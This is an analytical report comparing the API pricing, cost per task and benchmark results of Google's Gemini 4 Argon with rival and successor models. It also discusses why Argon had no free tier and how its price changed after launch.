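The price of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's best generally offered model before Argon, depends on the length of the prompt. If a prompt exceeds 200,000 input tokens, Google charges a higher rate for every token in the request, including the first 200,000. Argon's rate is the same at any prompt length (Puter, *Gemini API Pricing*, 2026).

| Dollars per million tokens | Input | Cached input | Output |
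|---|---|---|---|
| Argon, launch price | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Argon, standard price | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, up to 200,000 input tokens | $2.00 | $0.20 | $12.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, above 200,000 input tokens | $4.00 | $0.40 | $18.00 |

At the launch price, Argon cost less than the older model for any request that used the same number of tokens on both. Fresh input cost the same for short prompts and half as much for long ones, while cached input and output were always cheaper. Through November, price was therefore a reason to stay with the older model only if Argon used noticeably more tokens for the same job.

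The standard price reversed this for prompts of up to 200,000 input tokens, making Argon more expensive for every request of that size. Fresh input now costs twice as much and output two-thirds more, while cached input costs the same.

Above 200,000 tokens, fresh input costs the same on both models. Per million tokens, Argon's cached input is $0.20 cheaper and its output is $2 more expensive, so Argon is cheaper when a request has more than ten cached input tokens for every output token.

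Four requests show the pattern:

| Request | Argon, launch | Argon, standard | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 input (80,000 cached), 20,000 output | $0.248 | $0.496 | $0.296 |
| 190,000 input (none cached), 5,000 output | $0.430 | $0.860 | $0.440 |
| 300,000 input (none cached), 5,000 output | $0.650 | $1.300 | $1.290 |
| 300,000 input (250,000 cached), 10,000 output | $0.225 | $0.450 | $0.480 |

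Argon is still cheaper only for the last of the four requests. That request has 25 cached tokens for every output token, as might happen when a firm asks a series of short questions about a large set of documents. If the output grew to 30,000 tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro would be a cent cheaper.

Crossing Gemini 3.1 Pro's threshold can also nearly double the cost of a request. A request with exactly 200,000 fresh input tokens and 5,000 output tokens costs 46 cents, and one more input token raises the cost to 89 cents. On Argon, either request costs 90 cents at the standard price. A developer who can keep prompts just under the threshold therefore saves almost half by using Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the saving drops to about a cent just above it.

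For short prompts, Argon still costs more than Gemini 3.1 Pro when both use batch or flex. On batch, Argon costs $2 for fresh input and $10 for output, compared with $1 and $6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Argon's batch rate for fresh input is the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's ordinary rate, and its batch rate for output is lower.

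## Did Argon cost the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol?

Until 30 November 2026, Argon's launch price per token was the same as GPT-6.1 Sol's in the API for input, cached input and output. Since 1 December, Argon has cost exactly twice as much as Sol for all three.

Argon always cost more per task than Sol. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran both models on the same set of tasks, Argon cost an average of $1.99 per task at its launch price, and Sol cost $0.72.

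### The two price lists

OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026, the day before Google announced Argon (Schenck, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*). Sol was OpenAI's mid-priced model, between the small GPT-6 Luna and the company's most capable model, GPT-6 Astra. The rates for Sol and Astra below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*.

| Dollars per million tokens | Input | Cached input | Output |
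|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Argon, launch price | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Argon, standard price | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (reported by users) | $4.00 | – | $20.00 |

The Opus 5.5 rates are less certain than the rest because they come from a comment on a YouTube video, summarized in GYIBB's *Gemini 4 Argon Review (2026)* (2026), and not from Anthropic. If they are right, Argon's standard input and output prices are the same as Opus 5.5's.

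Argon launched at the same prices as GPT-6.1 Sol, including a 95% discount on cached input. That discount was new at both companies. Google had given 90% on Gemini 3.8 Flash, and OpenAI had given 90% on GPT-6 Sol, which GPT-6.1 Sol replaced after seven days. Google may have set Argon's price to match. It had a week to see the $2 and $10 prices, which were the same for GPT-6 Sol, but only a day to see OpenAI's new cache discount.

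A developer could benefit from the matching prices for about seven weeks. Sol was available through the API from its first day, according to AI Watch's *OpenAI、Astra並み性能を5分の1の価格で実現した「GPT-6.1 Sol」をリリース* (2026), whereas Argon reached ordinary API customers on 13 October. On Google Cloud, the prices were equal only after Google's rebate.

AI Watch gave $2 and $10 as Sol's standard rates, while Google's rates for Argon were promotional from the start. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI halved its price when it moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol, which implies that the older model cost $4 and $20. Argon's standard price is therefore the same as what OpenAI charged for this class of model before September.

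By the time Argon's price doubled, OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol. It was out by 18 November, according to a list of recent articles from Artificial Analysis (2026).

### Why equal prices can produce different bills

OpenAI calculates charges the same way Google does. OpenAI says on a help page that a model's prices are the same at every reasoning level unless otherwise noted, so a higher level raises the bill only by using more tokens.

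The law firm's request from the previous section had 20,000 fresh input tokens, 80,000 cached ones and 20,000 output tokens. At the launch price it cost 24.8 cents on Argon, and it would have cost the same on Sol if Sol had used the same number of tokens. If Sol had needed only 10,000 output tokens to reach an equally good answer, the request would have cost 14.8 cents.

The amount of input can also differ. The same contract may come to slightly more tokens on one model than on the other. The difference is far larger when the model works as an agent, because its own behavior then determines how much input there is. An agent that takes twice as many steps resends its history twice as many times, and the history grows with each step.

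The cost per task includes all of this, but it is a good guide only if the tasks resemble the buyer's own.

### What Artificial Analysis counts as a task

The firm runs each model through its Intelligence Index, a collection of tests that it combines into one score. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* lists the ten tests in version 4.3.2, the one it used for Argon and Sol. In four of them, the model works as an agent:

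- AA-Briefcase: office and research work
- GDPval-AA: tasks taken from real jobs
- AutomationBench-AA: workflows in business software
- Terminal-Bench 4.0: programming and other work through a computer's command line

The other six cover scientific programming, hard academic questions, professional documents, physics, factual knowledge and long texts.

A "task" can therefore be one exam question or a long piece of work. For example, GDPval-AA has 220 tasks in which the model must produce files, and a panel of judges compares the results in pairs, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

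In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced cost per task as the total cost of running the index divided by the number of tasks. Its Argon page instead describes an average of each test's cost per task, with the tests weighted as they are for the score. This stops a test with hundreds of short questions from dominating one with a few long tasks.

The firm published its Argon results on 30 September, when only selected users had access to the model. It ran Argon at "high", the highest of the model's three thinking levels, and the OpenAI models at "max".

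| Model and setting | Index score | Cost per task | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon (high), launch price | 53 | $1.99 | 62,000 |
| Argon (high), standard price | 53 | $3.98 | 62,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 52 | $0.72 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 53 | $3.26 | 27,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (high), reported by a user | 54 | $1.82 | – |

The $0.72 figure for Sol is reliable. Artificial Analysis published it on 29 September, although people often cite it from a user's comment on Hacker News.

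The Opus 5.5 row is based on a Hacker News comment that GYIBB summarized. I would trust it more than most such comments because commenters in the same discussion correctly reported the firm's figures for Argon and Sol.

At the launch price, Argon cost about 2.7 times as much per task as Sol and scored one point higher. It cost 61% as much per task as Astra, which had the same score. At the standard price, Argon cost about 5.5 times as much per task as Sol and 22% more than Astra, even though Astra's output tokens still cost 2.5 times as much as Argon's.

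### Where the $1.99 went

Argon's 62,000 output tokens, at $10 per million, account for 62 cents of its $1.99 cost, or less than a third. The usual explanation, that Argon writes too much, leaves most of the cost unexplained, even though it wrote more than twice as much as Astra.

The remaining $1.37 must be for ordinary input, both fresh and cached. Artificial Analysis already counts hidden reasoning as output, and its formula excludes search fees because it covers only token charges. Google charges nothing to put Argon's input into the cache.

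The comparison with Sol supports this. Argon cost $1.27 more per task than Sol at identical rates. Output could account for at most 62 cents of that difference, even if Sol had produced none. More than half must come from input, because Argon used more input tokens or because less of its input was cached.

Artificial Analysis also found that Argon generated 110 million tokens over the whole index, about a third more than the median of 82 million for comparable models.

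The agent from the previous section shows how input can grow this large. It starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 3,000 at every step, of which it writes 1,000 itself. Here is its bill at the launch price, first for the original 30 steps and then for 60, assuming that the cache works every time:

| | 30 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 107,000 tokens, $0.214 | 197,000 tokens, $0.394 |
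| Cached input | 1,798,000 tokens, $0.180 | 6,313,000 tokens, $0.631 |
| Output | 30,000 tokens, $0.300 | 60,000 tokens, $0.600 |
| Total | $0.694 | $1.625 |

Doubling the steps doubles the output but multiplies the cached input by three and a half. The 60-step job writes about as much as Argon did on an average task, and output is 37% of its bill. One cache miss on the last step would add 37 cents and bring the total to $1.99. The exact match is a coincidence, but a long job and an occasional cache miss are enough to produce a bill of this size.

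Output length still affects input costs, because much of what an agent writes becomes input at the next step. The user pays for that text once at the output rate, then again at a lower rate at each step while it remains in the history.

Input also mattered to the cost of OpenAI's own models. GPT-6.1 Sol had the same input and output rates as GPT-6 Sol and produced 10% to 30% more output, yet its cost per task fell from $1.05 to $0.72. The saving must have come from input, through the lower cache rate, fewer input tokens, or both.

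For Astra, 27,000 output tokens at $50 per million come to $1.35, which leaves $1.91 for input. Astra's rate for fresh input was five times Argon's launch rate, and its rate for cached input was ten times Argon's. If the same share of each model's input was cached, Argon must have used roughly four to seven times as many input tokens as Astra. If a smaller share of Argon's input was cached, the difference was smaller.

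### Did GPT-6 Astra score 53 or 57?

Both numbers circulate, but 53 is the one to compare with Argon, because Artificial Analysis gave it for Astra at max in the same article.

The 57 probably comes from a different version of the index. Artificial Analysis changes the tests from time to time, which moves the scores. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 on version 4.1. It would be odd if OpenAI's best model three months later were weaker than Opus 4.8, so its 53 on version 4.3.2 more likely means the tests had become harder.

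A different reasoning setting could also explain the discrepancy. More reasoning doesn't always raise a score. On the firm's separate index for coding agents, Sol scored three points higher at "xhigh" than at max. Whatever the explanation, comparing Astra's 57 with Argon's 53 would suggest a four-point gap that the firm didn't find when it tested them together.

Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon, one of Argon's successors, cost $6.44 a task in November. If the tasks had changed by then, that figure can't be compared directly with Argon's $3.98.

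### What the extra money bought

The one-point difference on the index is negligible, but the two models had different strengths. Argon came first on AutomationBench-AA with 78%, seven points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored 57%, behind Sonnet 5.5 (64%), Opus 5.5 (60%) and Astra (59%), but 53 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored about 4%.

On AA-Briefcase, Argon met 65% of the graders' specific requirements, the highest rate Artificial Analysis had recorded, but it did much worse on presentation. For a law firm, this would mean a memo that covers most of the requested points but needs tidying up.

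The models differed most in how often they guessed. AA-Omniscience consists of factual questions that a model can decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is, in effect, how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it failed to get right. Argon's rate was 15%, compared with 51% for Astra and 54% for Sol.

Argon also knew less. It answered 50% of the questions correctly and Astra answered 63%. Sol's accuracy works out at about 62%, judging by its hallucination rate and overall score. Out of 100 questions, that gives roughly:

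| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 50 | 8 | 42 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 20 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 |

Argon and Sol tied at 42 on the overall score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the choice between them depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a false statement in a contract review harms the firm more than a correct one helps it, Argon is better. For brainstorming, or when someone will check every answer anyway, Sol's dozen extra correct answers matter more.

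Some users doubted that Argon's results would carry over to real work. GYIBB collected complaints that Google tunes its models to do well on benchmarks, and one commenter found Gemini models good only for extracting data. GYIBB last updated that review on 4 October, nine days before the general release, so few of these people can have used Argon, and their complaints are mostly evidence about earlier Gemini models.

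### Which model was cheaper for which work?

List prices are a good guide to the cost of getting short answers from long documents, because the customer decides how much input there is and the model writes little. Sending 100,000 fresh input tokens and getting 1,000 back cost 21 cents on either Argon or Sol through November. Since the promotion ended, the same request has cost 42 cents on Argon, making Sol the cheaper of the two. It costs $1.05 on Astra.

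Sol seems to have been cheaper than Argon throughout for long agent jobs, judging by the Artificial Analysis index. The firm found no cheaper model that was equally intelligent at any of Sol's reasoning settings. For coding agents, Sol at xhigh scored a point above Astra for less than 15% of the cost per task. Opus 5.5 at max was expensive for this work, at $12.61 a task in the firm's November tests.

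Argon would cost the same as Sol today only if it did a job with half as many tokens, in the same mix of input and output. On the index, it used far more tokens than Sol.

For work that would otherwise go to Astra, Argon was cheaper at the launch price. At the standard price, Astra is cheaper on the average index task, but Argon still costs much less for reading documents, where it has less opportunity to use extra tokens.

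Argon's batch and flex rates, for work that can wait, now match Sol's ordinary rates. The comparison isn't like-for-like if OpenAI also discounts Sol for slower service.

The cost of checking the work can outweigh all of these differences. When software can test the result automatically, as with much programming, Sol's low price allows several attempts. Two Sol runs cost less than one Argon run at the launch price, and five cost less than one at the standard price. But when a lawyer has to read the result at $300 an hour, the $3.26 that Argon now adds to an average task equals about 39 seconds of the lawyer's time, so Argon is cheaper if its greater caution saves a minute of checking.

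## Why was there no free version, and did that limit Argon's appeal?

On 13 October 2026, people who didn't pay could not use Argon in the Gemini app or through the API, and Google announced no date for free access. Google cited safety as its reason for releasing the model in stages, but that explains the delay better than it explains the fee. Google more likely charged because of the cost of running Argon and its shortage of computing capacity, though this is an inference.

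Most of the app's users had no access to Argon because Google charged for it, but it is much less clear how many of them would have wanted it. A month later, Google gave these users Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a cheaper model that scored slightly higher than Argon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

### What people could use for free

Google reduced free users' access to its models just before Argon arrived. Google's help page *Changes to Gemini model access and limits* divides the app's models into three classes: Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro. From 9 October, people without a plan could use only Flash-Lite. AI Plus subscribers could also use Flash, but Pro required AI Pro or AI Ultra.

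Mehta (2026) reported in *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans* that free users got Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They could no longer pick a model themselves, because "Auto" was the only option left in their menu, according to Li (2026) in *Free Gemini users now on ‘Auto’ models as app adds thinking levels*.

Until then, free accounts could use Gemini 3.6 Flash and, within tight limits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Sanz (2026). *¿Gemini te va peor?* also reported that the free model could now hold only 32,000 tokens of a conversation, or about 24,000 words. The law firm's 80,000-token contract wouldn't fit, so a free user would have to split it into three pieces, and the model could miss connections between clauses in different pieces.

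The API's free tier still included Gemini 3.8 Flash, so developers could use a much stronger model for free than ordinary people could.

The title of Google's announcement called Argon "available for everyone". That is accurate if "everyone" means every type of customer, since the description lists "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers", but people using the free app could not use Argon that day.

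### Who criticized the paid-only release?

The clearest complaint on launch day came from a Canadian phone site. Quintet (2026) wrote in *Gemini 4 Argon Rolls Out in Canada*, "For everyday users, there's a catch," and noted that Google had announced no free access.

Sanz was harsher, calling the free version of Gemini "much worse" and saying that Google had ended the biggest advantage of free accounts. But Sanz's article is about the removal of 3.6 Flash and 3.1 Pro. It came out several hours before Argon's general release and doesn't mention the model. Mehta's article, from 5 October, is also about the cuts and describes them as a downgrade for AI Plus subscribers too.

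(Sanz told readers that an AI Plus subscription would bring both lost models back. On Google's table it brings back only Flash. Google said it would email AI Plus subscribers about when their own cuts took effect, so some of them may have kept 3.1 Pro for a while.)

It is reasonable to argue more broadly that a paid-only model has little mainstream effect, though none of these three writers did. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said on 28 October that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). Most of them presumably don't pay. If they never see Argon, it can't change how they work or what they think of Gemini, however well it does on benchmarks.

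Romero (2024) similarly argued in *Here's Why AI Isn't Worth My $20/Month* that the key feature of OpenAI's GPT-4o was that consumers could use it for free, not its voice or benchmark ranking. Most people had been using the older GPT-3.5 and thought it was the best model available. On this view, free users judge a company by its free model because they have nothing else to judge it by. Google's free model in October 2026 was 3.5 Flash-Lite.

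### Would everyday users have noticed the difference?

A separate criticism is that most people don't need a model like Argon, whether or not it's free. In TechRadar's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon just landed in the Gemini model picker*, published on 27 October, Eric Hal Schwartz accepted that Argon could untangle millions of lines of code, but thought it "a little much for helping write an email".

The two criticisms partly conflict. If ordinary users would have noticed little improvement, keeping Argon from them did little harm and saved Google a lot of computing. The paid-only release was a serious mistake only if many free users had work that Argon would have done noticeably better.

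Oberoi thought it was also better at regular tasks, with improved writing, fewer clichés and less repetition. These are Google's claims about its own model, but they concern qualities people would notice in an email. Argon's low rate of wrong guesses in Artificial Analysis' tests could also matter to people asking everyday factual questions, although some would be annoyed by how often it declined to answer.

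Argon's appeal also depended on which model a user already had. The subscribers TechRadar was addressing had 3.1 Pro, already a strong model, while free users would have been moving up from Flash-Lite. Sanz found Flash-Lite perfectly capable of translation and simple questions, but expected the loss of the better models to hurt people who upload many PDFs, analyze a lot of data or do more advanced research. Those free users would probably have gained the most from Argon, for example a student with a 200-page report or someone trying to make sense of a mortgage contract.

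I think Schwartz is right about emails, but wrong if the point covers everything an ordinary person does. Most people have a hard document to deal with now and then. That occasional need is a weak reason to pay $19.99 every month, though, so a small free allowance would have suited these users.

### Why did Google charge for it?

Google's safety reasons justify testing a model before release and checking the background of anyone who gets the version without guardrails. They only weakly justify requiring a subscription, because anyone with a payment card, including an attacker, can buy AI Pro. Payment does leave a record and makes it more expensive to open hundreds of accounts, so charging may have helped a little.

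For the October cuts to free access, Google's help page gives the new rules without a reason.

It does, however, show how Google rations computing. AI Plus subscribers get twice the free allowance and AI Pro subscribers get four times as much, while the two Ultra plans work out to 20 and 80 times. A model that reasons at length uses up these allowances faster.

That makes cost a plausible reason for having no free Argon. Another is capacity, because when a company is short of chips, as Shao found Google was, it can't use the chips serving free users to serve people who would pay. A third is that people are more likely to subscribe if the best model comes only with a subscription. Google comes closest to saying this about the API, where it lists access to its "most advanced models" as a benefit of the paid tier.

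| Possible reason | Did Google give it? |
|---|---|
| Safety testing | Yes, as a reason for the staged release |
| Access to the best models as a benefit of paying | Yes, for the API |
| Cost of long reasoning | Inference, from Google's rules on usage limits |
| Shortage of computing capacity | Inference, from Shao's reporting |
| Persuading free app users to subscribe | Inference |

None of these reasons required Google to shut out free users completely. PhoneArena reported that when demand for Gemini 3 Pro was high, Google limited free use and left the paid plans unchanged. Google could have offered limited free use of Argon too, perhaps a few prompts a week.

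### What would free access have cost?

If each user used 20,000 output tokens a month from Argon, that output would cost 40 cents per user at the standard price of $20 per million tokens. For a billion users, the total would be $400 million a month, or $4.8 billion a year, excluding input tokens.

This is fairly light use, enough for about 64 answers as long as the one in Google Cloud's "Why is the sky blue?" sample, but far fewer once Argon's hidden reasoning is included. Argon averaged 62,000 output tokens per task on the demanding tasks in the Artificial Analysis index. If every user gave it one such task each month, the output would cost $1.24 billion at the standard price.

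The $400 million is what outside customers would pay for that many tokens. Google's own cost is probably much lower, because the list price also has to cover research, staff and profit. Google also sells the same output for half as much through batch and flex. If serving the tokens costs Google a quarter of the list price, the bill falls to $100 million a month, but the actual share isn't public.

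The estimate also assumes too many users. Many of the billion would never open Argon, and those who did would be using it instead of Flash-Lite, which also costs money to run, so the relevant cost to Google is the difference between the two. If one user in twenty generated 20,000 tokens a month, the output would be worth $20 million at list price.

The list price is the right number to use only when Google has more paying demand than it can serve, because it then loses what a customer would have paid for the tokens it gives away. For the first seven weeks, that price was $10 per million output tokens rather than $20. How often Google had to turn away API customers to serve the app is unknown, so this is a reason to take the larger figures seriously, but it doesn't establish how much Google would have lost.

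If a billion users each used 20,000 tokens a month, Google would have to generate 20 trillion tokens a month, or about 7.7 million every second. ModelIndex measured a speed of 105 tokens a second for each answer. At that speed, Google would have about 73,000 answers in progress at any moment on average, and many more at busy times. Chips can work on many answers at once, so this doesn't show how many chips Google would need, but it would be a large commitment for a company already short of them.

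Google could have afforded a small free allowance, but it would not have given each person much use. If Google had given away $10 million of output a month at the standard price, a billion people would each have received 500 tokens, which might not cover the reasoning for one question. Limiting the offer to 25 million people would have raised that to 20,000 tokens each, but Google would have had to choose who got access, as it did when it offered free Antigravity access to 10,000 scientists.

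For an individual, a subscription costs far more than light use through the API. The fee for AI Pro would buy almost exactly a million output tokens at the standard API price, or fifty times the amount in this example. The subscription includes other things, and most people don't want to set up an API account to save $19, but someone who needed Argon twice a month had no cheap option in the app.

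### What did free developers miss?

The case for a free API tier is different, because developers use it to build things for other people. *Gemini API Free Tier's Role*, a post on Google's developer forum from before Argon, argues that free access lets new developers test an app thoroughly before releasing it, without fearing a huge bill. The writer also wants people who learn and teach with the API to have some assurance that free access won't disappear during a demonstration, and complains that one free allowance for generating images had dropped from 1,000 to 100.

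A developer can use another model, such as 3.8 Flash, to check that the software sends requests properly and handles errors, but this won't show how many tokens Argon will use, which largely determines the bill.

For most working developers, though, paying was a small obstacle. The law firm's sample request cost 24.8 cents at the launch price, so a hundred test runs cost about $25. Spending caps also prevent runaway bills for developers who set them. Students and teachers had more reason to complain. If each student in a class of 30 had run that request twenty times, the total would have been about $149, and someone would have had to put a card on the account.

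### Did rivals give their best models away?

AI companies usually didn't give free users their best models, but they tended to give them something from a new generation straight away. When Anthropic launched Claude 4 in May 2025, free users got the mid-sized Sonnet 4, while the larger Opus 4 required a subscription. OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users GPT-5 on its release in August 2025, with lower limits than subscribers had, and kept GPT-5 Pro, a version that reasoned for longer, for more expensive plans.

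By that standard, charging for Argon was normal, but Google's decision to release the first Gemini 4 model without a smaller one for free users was unusual. Free users of the Gemini app had no Gemini 4 model until a smaller one arrived 30 days later.

These earlier launches support the claim that companies commonly reserve a top model for subscribers, but they don't show that Google was stricter than OpenAI or Anthropic when Argon came out in October 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had both replaced their models by then, and their API price lists don't show which models free users could use in ChatGPT and Claude.

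### Gemini 4 Hydrogen

Google released Hydrogen on 12 November. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it "our daily driver for agentic workflows" and described it as fast and cheap to run. Gizchina's *Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen Launches with Faster AI and Smarter Search* (2026) described the model as putting speed ahead of deep reasoning and meant for daily tasks such as writing, coding, research and working with files.

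This time "everyone" included people who didn't pay. Free users got Hydrogen through the app's automatic selection, while subscribers could choose it manually, according to 凤凰网's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen来了，所有人都能用* ("Gemini 4 Hydrogen is here, and everyone can use it", 2026). Stein (2026) announced in *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* that Google had also added it to Search worldwide, in every language AI Mode supports.

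Developers also got a free API tier. On the paid tier, Hydrogen costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, according to Digital Matters' *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Is Generally Available* (2026).

| | Hydrogen | Argon, launch price | Argon, standard price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $1.50 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Output, per million tokens | $7.50 | $10.00 | $20.00 |
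| 100,000 fresh input and 20,000 output tokens | $0.30 | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| 20,000 output tokens for a billion users | $150 million | $200 million | $400 million |
| Free in the Gemini app | Yes | No | No |
| Free through the API | Yes | No | No |

Hydrogen's tokens now cost 62.5% less than Argon's. If the two prices are roughly proportional to Google's costs, that largely explains why Hydrogen could be free and Argon couldn't. Google also says that Hydrogen, at its default "high" thinking level, finishes tasks 2.5 times as fast as Gemini 3.8 Flash and makes up facts over 80% less often, 凤凰网 reported. A model that finishes sooner may well use the hardware for less time, which would help with a shortage of chips.

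*Gemini 4 Neon explained* (Ellis, 2026) reports that Hydrogen scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index at "xhigh", the highest of its four thinking levels. Argon had scored 53 at its highest level. The two scores may come from different versions of the index, but 凤凰网 also reported that Hydrogen was ahead of Argon. Either way, a one-point lead is too small to matter.

Free users probably didn't get the version that scored 54. In October, Google offered low, medium and high effort in the app, but not xhigh, and higher effort used up the allowance faster. Free users also got Hydrogen only if the automatic selection gave it to them. Two models with the same average can still differ on particular tasks. Google built Argon for long, difficult jobs, and someone with such a job might still have preferred it.

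Even so, Hydrogen answers most of the criticism about reach. A free user in late November had a model in the same class as the one Google had been charging for in October, and didn't have to open the Gemini app to use it. It doesn't answer the complaint that Google keeps its best model for subscribers, because Google released Carbon and Neon, which scored 60 and 61, to paying users in the same month. In the app, the change looked like this:

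| | Free | AI Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Early October | 3.6 Flash, limited 3.1 Pro | 3.1 Pro |
| 13 October | 3.5 Flash-Lite | Argon |
| Late November | Hydrogen | Neon |

The gap between the free and paid columns was widest in Argon's first month, partly because Argon improved the paid version and partly because the cuts on 9 October made the free version worse around the same time.

### Did paid-only access change what people did?

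The usage and subscription figures can't show whether the lack of a free version limited Argon's appeal. The Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to a billion over a year, and Argon had been on general release for only fifteen days when Alphabet announced the total. Nearly all of that growth came while free users still had the better models. The total also doesn't separate subscribers from other users, so it doesn't show how many people could open Argon or how many did.

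PhoneArena polled its readers when Google limited free use of Gemini 3 Pro, and the results hint at how people react to such limits. Of 26 voters, 20 said they would turn to the free allowances of other AI tools, and 6 said their work required extensive use of AI. The sample is far too small to generalize from, and phone-site readers who vote in such polls are hardly typical. Those who said they would switch also may not have done so.

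New subscriptions in the weeks after 13 October would be better evidence. However, Google had taken 3.6 Flash away from free users only four days earlier, so a rise might reflect people trying to get it back rather than interest in Argon. Flash was available with AI Plus for $4.99, while Argon required AI Pro at $19.99, so a rise mainly in AI Pro would suggest that Argon attracted subscribers. The useful period would end on 12 November, when Hydrogen gave free users another reason not to pay.

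## What happened to Argon and its price after the launch?

Google doubled Argon's price on 1 December 2026, as planned, and began withdrawing the model the same day. From 15 December, Google will send every Argon request on the Gemini API to Carbon, a newer Gemini 4 model with the same token prices. In the Gemini app, Argon lasted about five weeks before Neon, another newer model, replaced it on 18 November.

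As of 6 December, developers can still use Argon through the Gemini API at the standard price. Google Cloud also offers it and will probably keep it until at least October 2027.

### Carbon, a stronger model at the same price

Google announced Carbon on 28 October, fifteen days after Argon's general release. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported that only selected members of the Fairwind Program could use it at first. Google promised a wider release "as soon as possible", once it had collected feedback and adjusted the guardrails. The wider release took thirteen days, as it had with Argon.

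Franzen reported that Carbon was much better than Argon at coding and knowledge work but trailed several rivals on professional tasks. Carbon also had a higher hallucination rate than Argon on a test of factual knowledge, so a law firm that had chosen Argon because it guessed less often had a reason to keep using it.

On 10 November, Google released Carbon to "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Among consumers, only AI Ultra subscribers got it. Google still recommended Argon for most work.

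Four weeks after Argon went on general sale, developers could also use Carbon, a stronger model in the same family, at the same token prices of $2 and $10. Prices for both models were due to double on the same day.

### Neon replaces Argon in the app

Google released Neon, which sits between Hydrogen and Carbon in the range, on 18 November. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a cheaper way to do complex coding and analysis. *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app, where Argon had been available for 36 days.

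AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers could choose Neon in the app and Antigravity. Neither the change nor Argon's price increase in December affected their bills.

It is unclear whether Antigravity still offers Argon. Google's withdrawal notice covers AI Studio and API requests but doesn't mention Antigravity, and Neon's arrival there doesn't prove that Google removed the older model.

### The price increase on 1 December

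Google raised the price as scheduled. In its API release notes for 1 December, which Releasebot reproduces, Google confirmed that the introductory period for Argon and Carbon had ended on 30 November and that the standard price now applied. Faisal reported the same day that batch, flex and priority rates had doubled too.

Developers had plenty of warning of the price increase, which Radar Digital reported on 14 October, the day after Argon's release. But EconoTimes' *Google Sets Gemini 4 Carbon API Rates at $4 and $20* (2026) pointed out that Google had given no hour or time zone for Carbon's increase. For a job that produced 10 million output tokens that night, the difference between the old and new rates was $100.

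Faisal gives the example of a coding agent that sends 20,000 input tokens and receives 5,000 output tokens. That call cost 9 cents in November and costs 18 cents now. In a second example, a team makes 10,000 calls a month with a large cached prompt, and its bill rises from about $1,140 to $2,280. If the model's reasoning then doubled the output, the bill would rise by another $1,600 to $3,880, so output must already have made up about 70% of the $2,280.

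Faisal also lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, the same prices that users had reported in October.

### How Neon became the cheaper model

Neon had no introductory price. It has cost $3 for input and $15 for output since its release, so it was more expensive than Argon for its first thirteen days and has been cheaper ever since. The last column shows the law firm's request with 20,000 fresh input tokens, 80,000 cached ones and 20,000 output tokens.

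| Dollars per million tokens | Input | Cached input | Output | Law firm's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon and Carbon, through 30 November | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.248 |
| Neon | $3.00 | $0.15 | $15.00 | $0.372 |
| Argon and Carbon, from 1 December | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $0.496 |

Each of Neon's three rates was 50% above Argon's in November and is now 25% below. If both models use the same number of tokens, the percentage difference in cost is the same for any mix of input and output. Neon is now cheaper than Argon unless it uses at least a third more tokens of every kind.

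Neon could easily produce more output if a developer changes only the model's name. Google Cloud lists "medium" as Argon's default thinking level and "high" as Neon's, so a program that relies on the default will make Neon reason for longer. In the law firm's request, Neon costs more than Argon once its output exceeds about 28,300 tokens, or 41% more than Argon's 20,000. Setting Neon to medium should avoid much of the extra output.

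From 12 January 2027, Google will charge for putting Neon's input into the cache, which will narrow the gap slightly. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* gives the rate as $3.75 per million tokens. If Google applies this rate in place of the ordinary $3, and all 20,000 fresh tokens go into the cache, the request will cost 38.7 cents on Neon, still well below 49.6 cents.

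### Cost per task for Neon and Carbon

Constantin reported the following results from Artificial Analysis:

| | Neon | Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per task at standard prices | $6.44 | $7.76 |
| Output tokens per second | about 110 | about 57 |
| Intelligence Index score | 61 | 60 |

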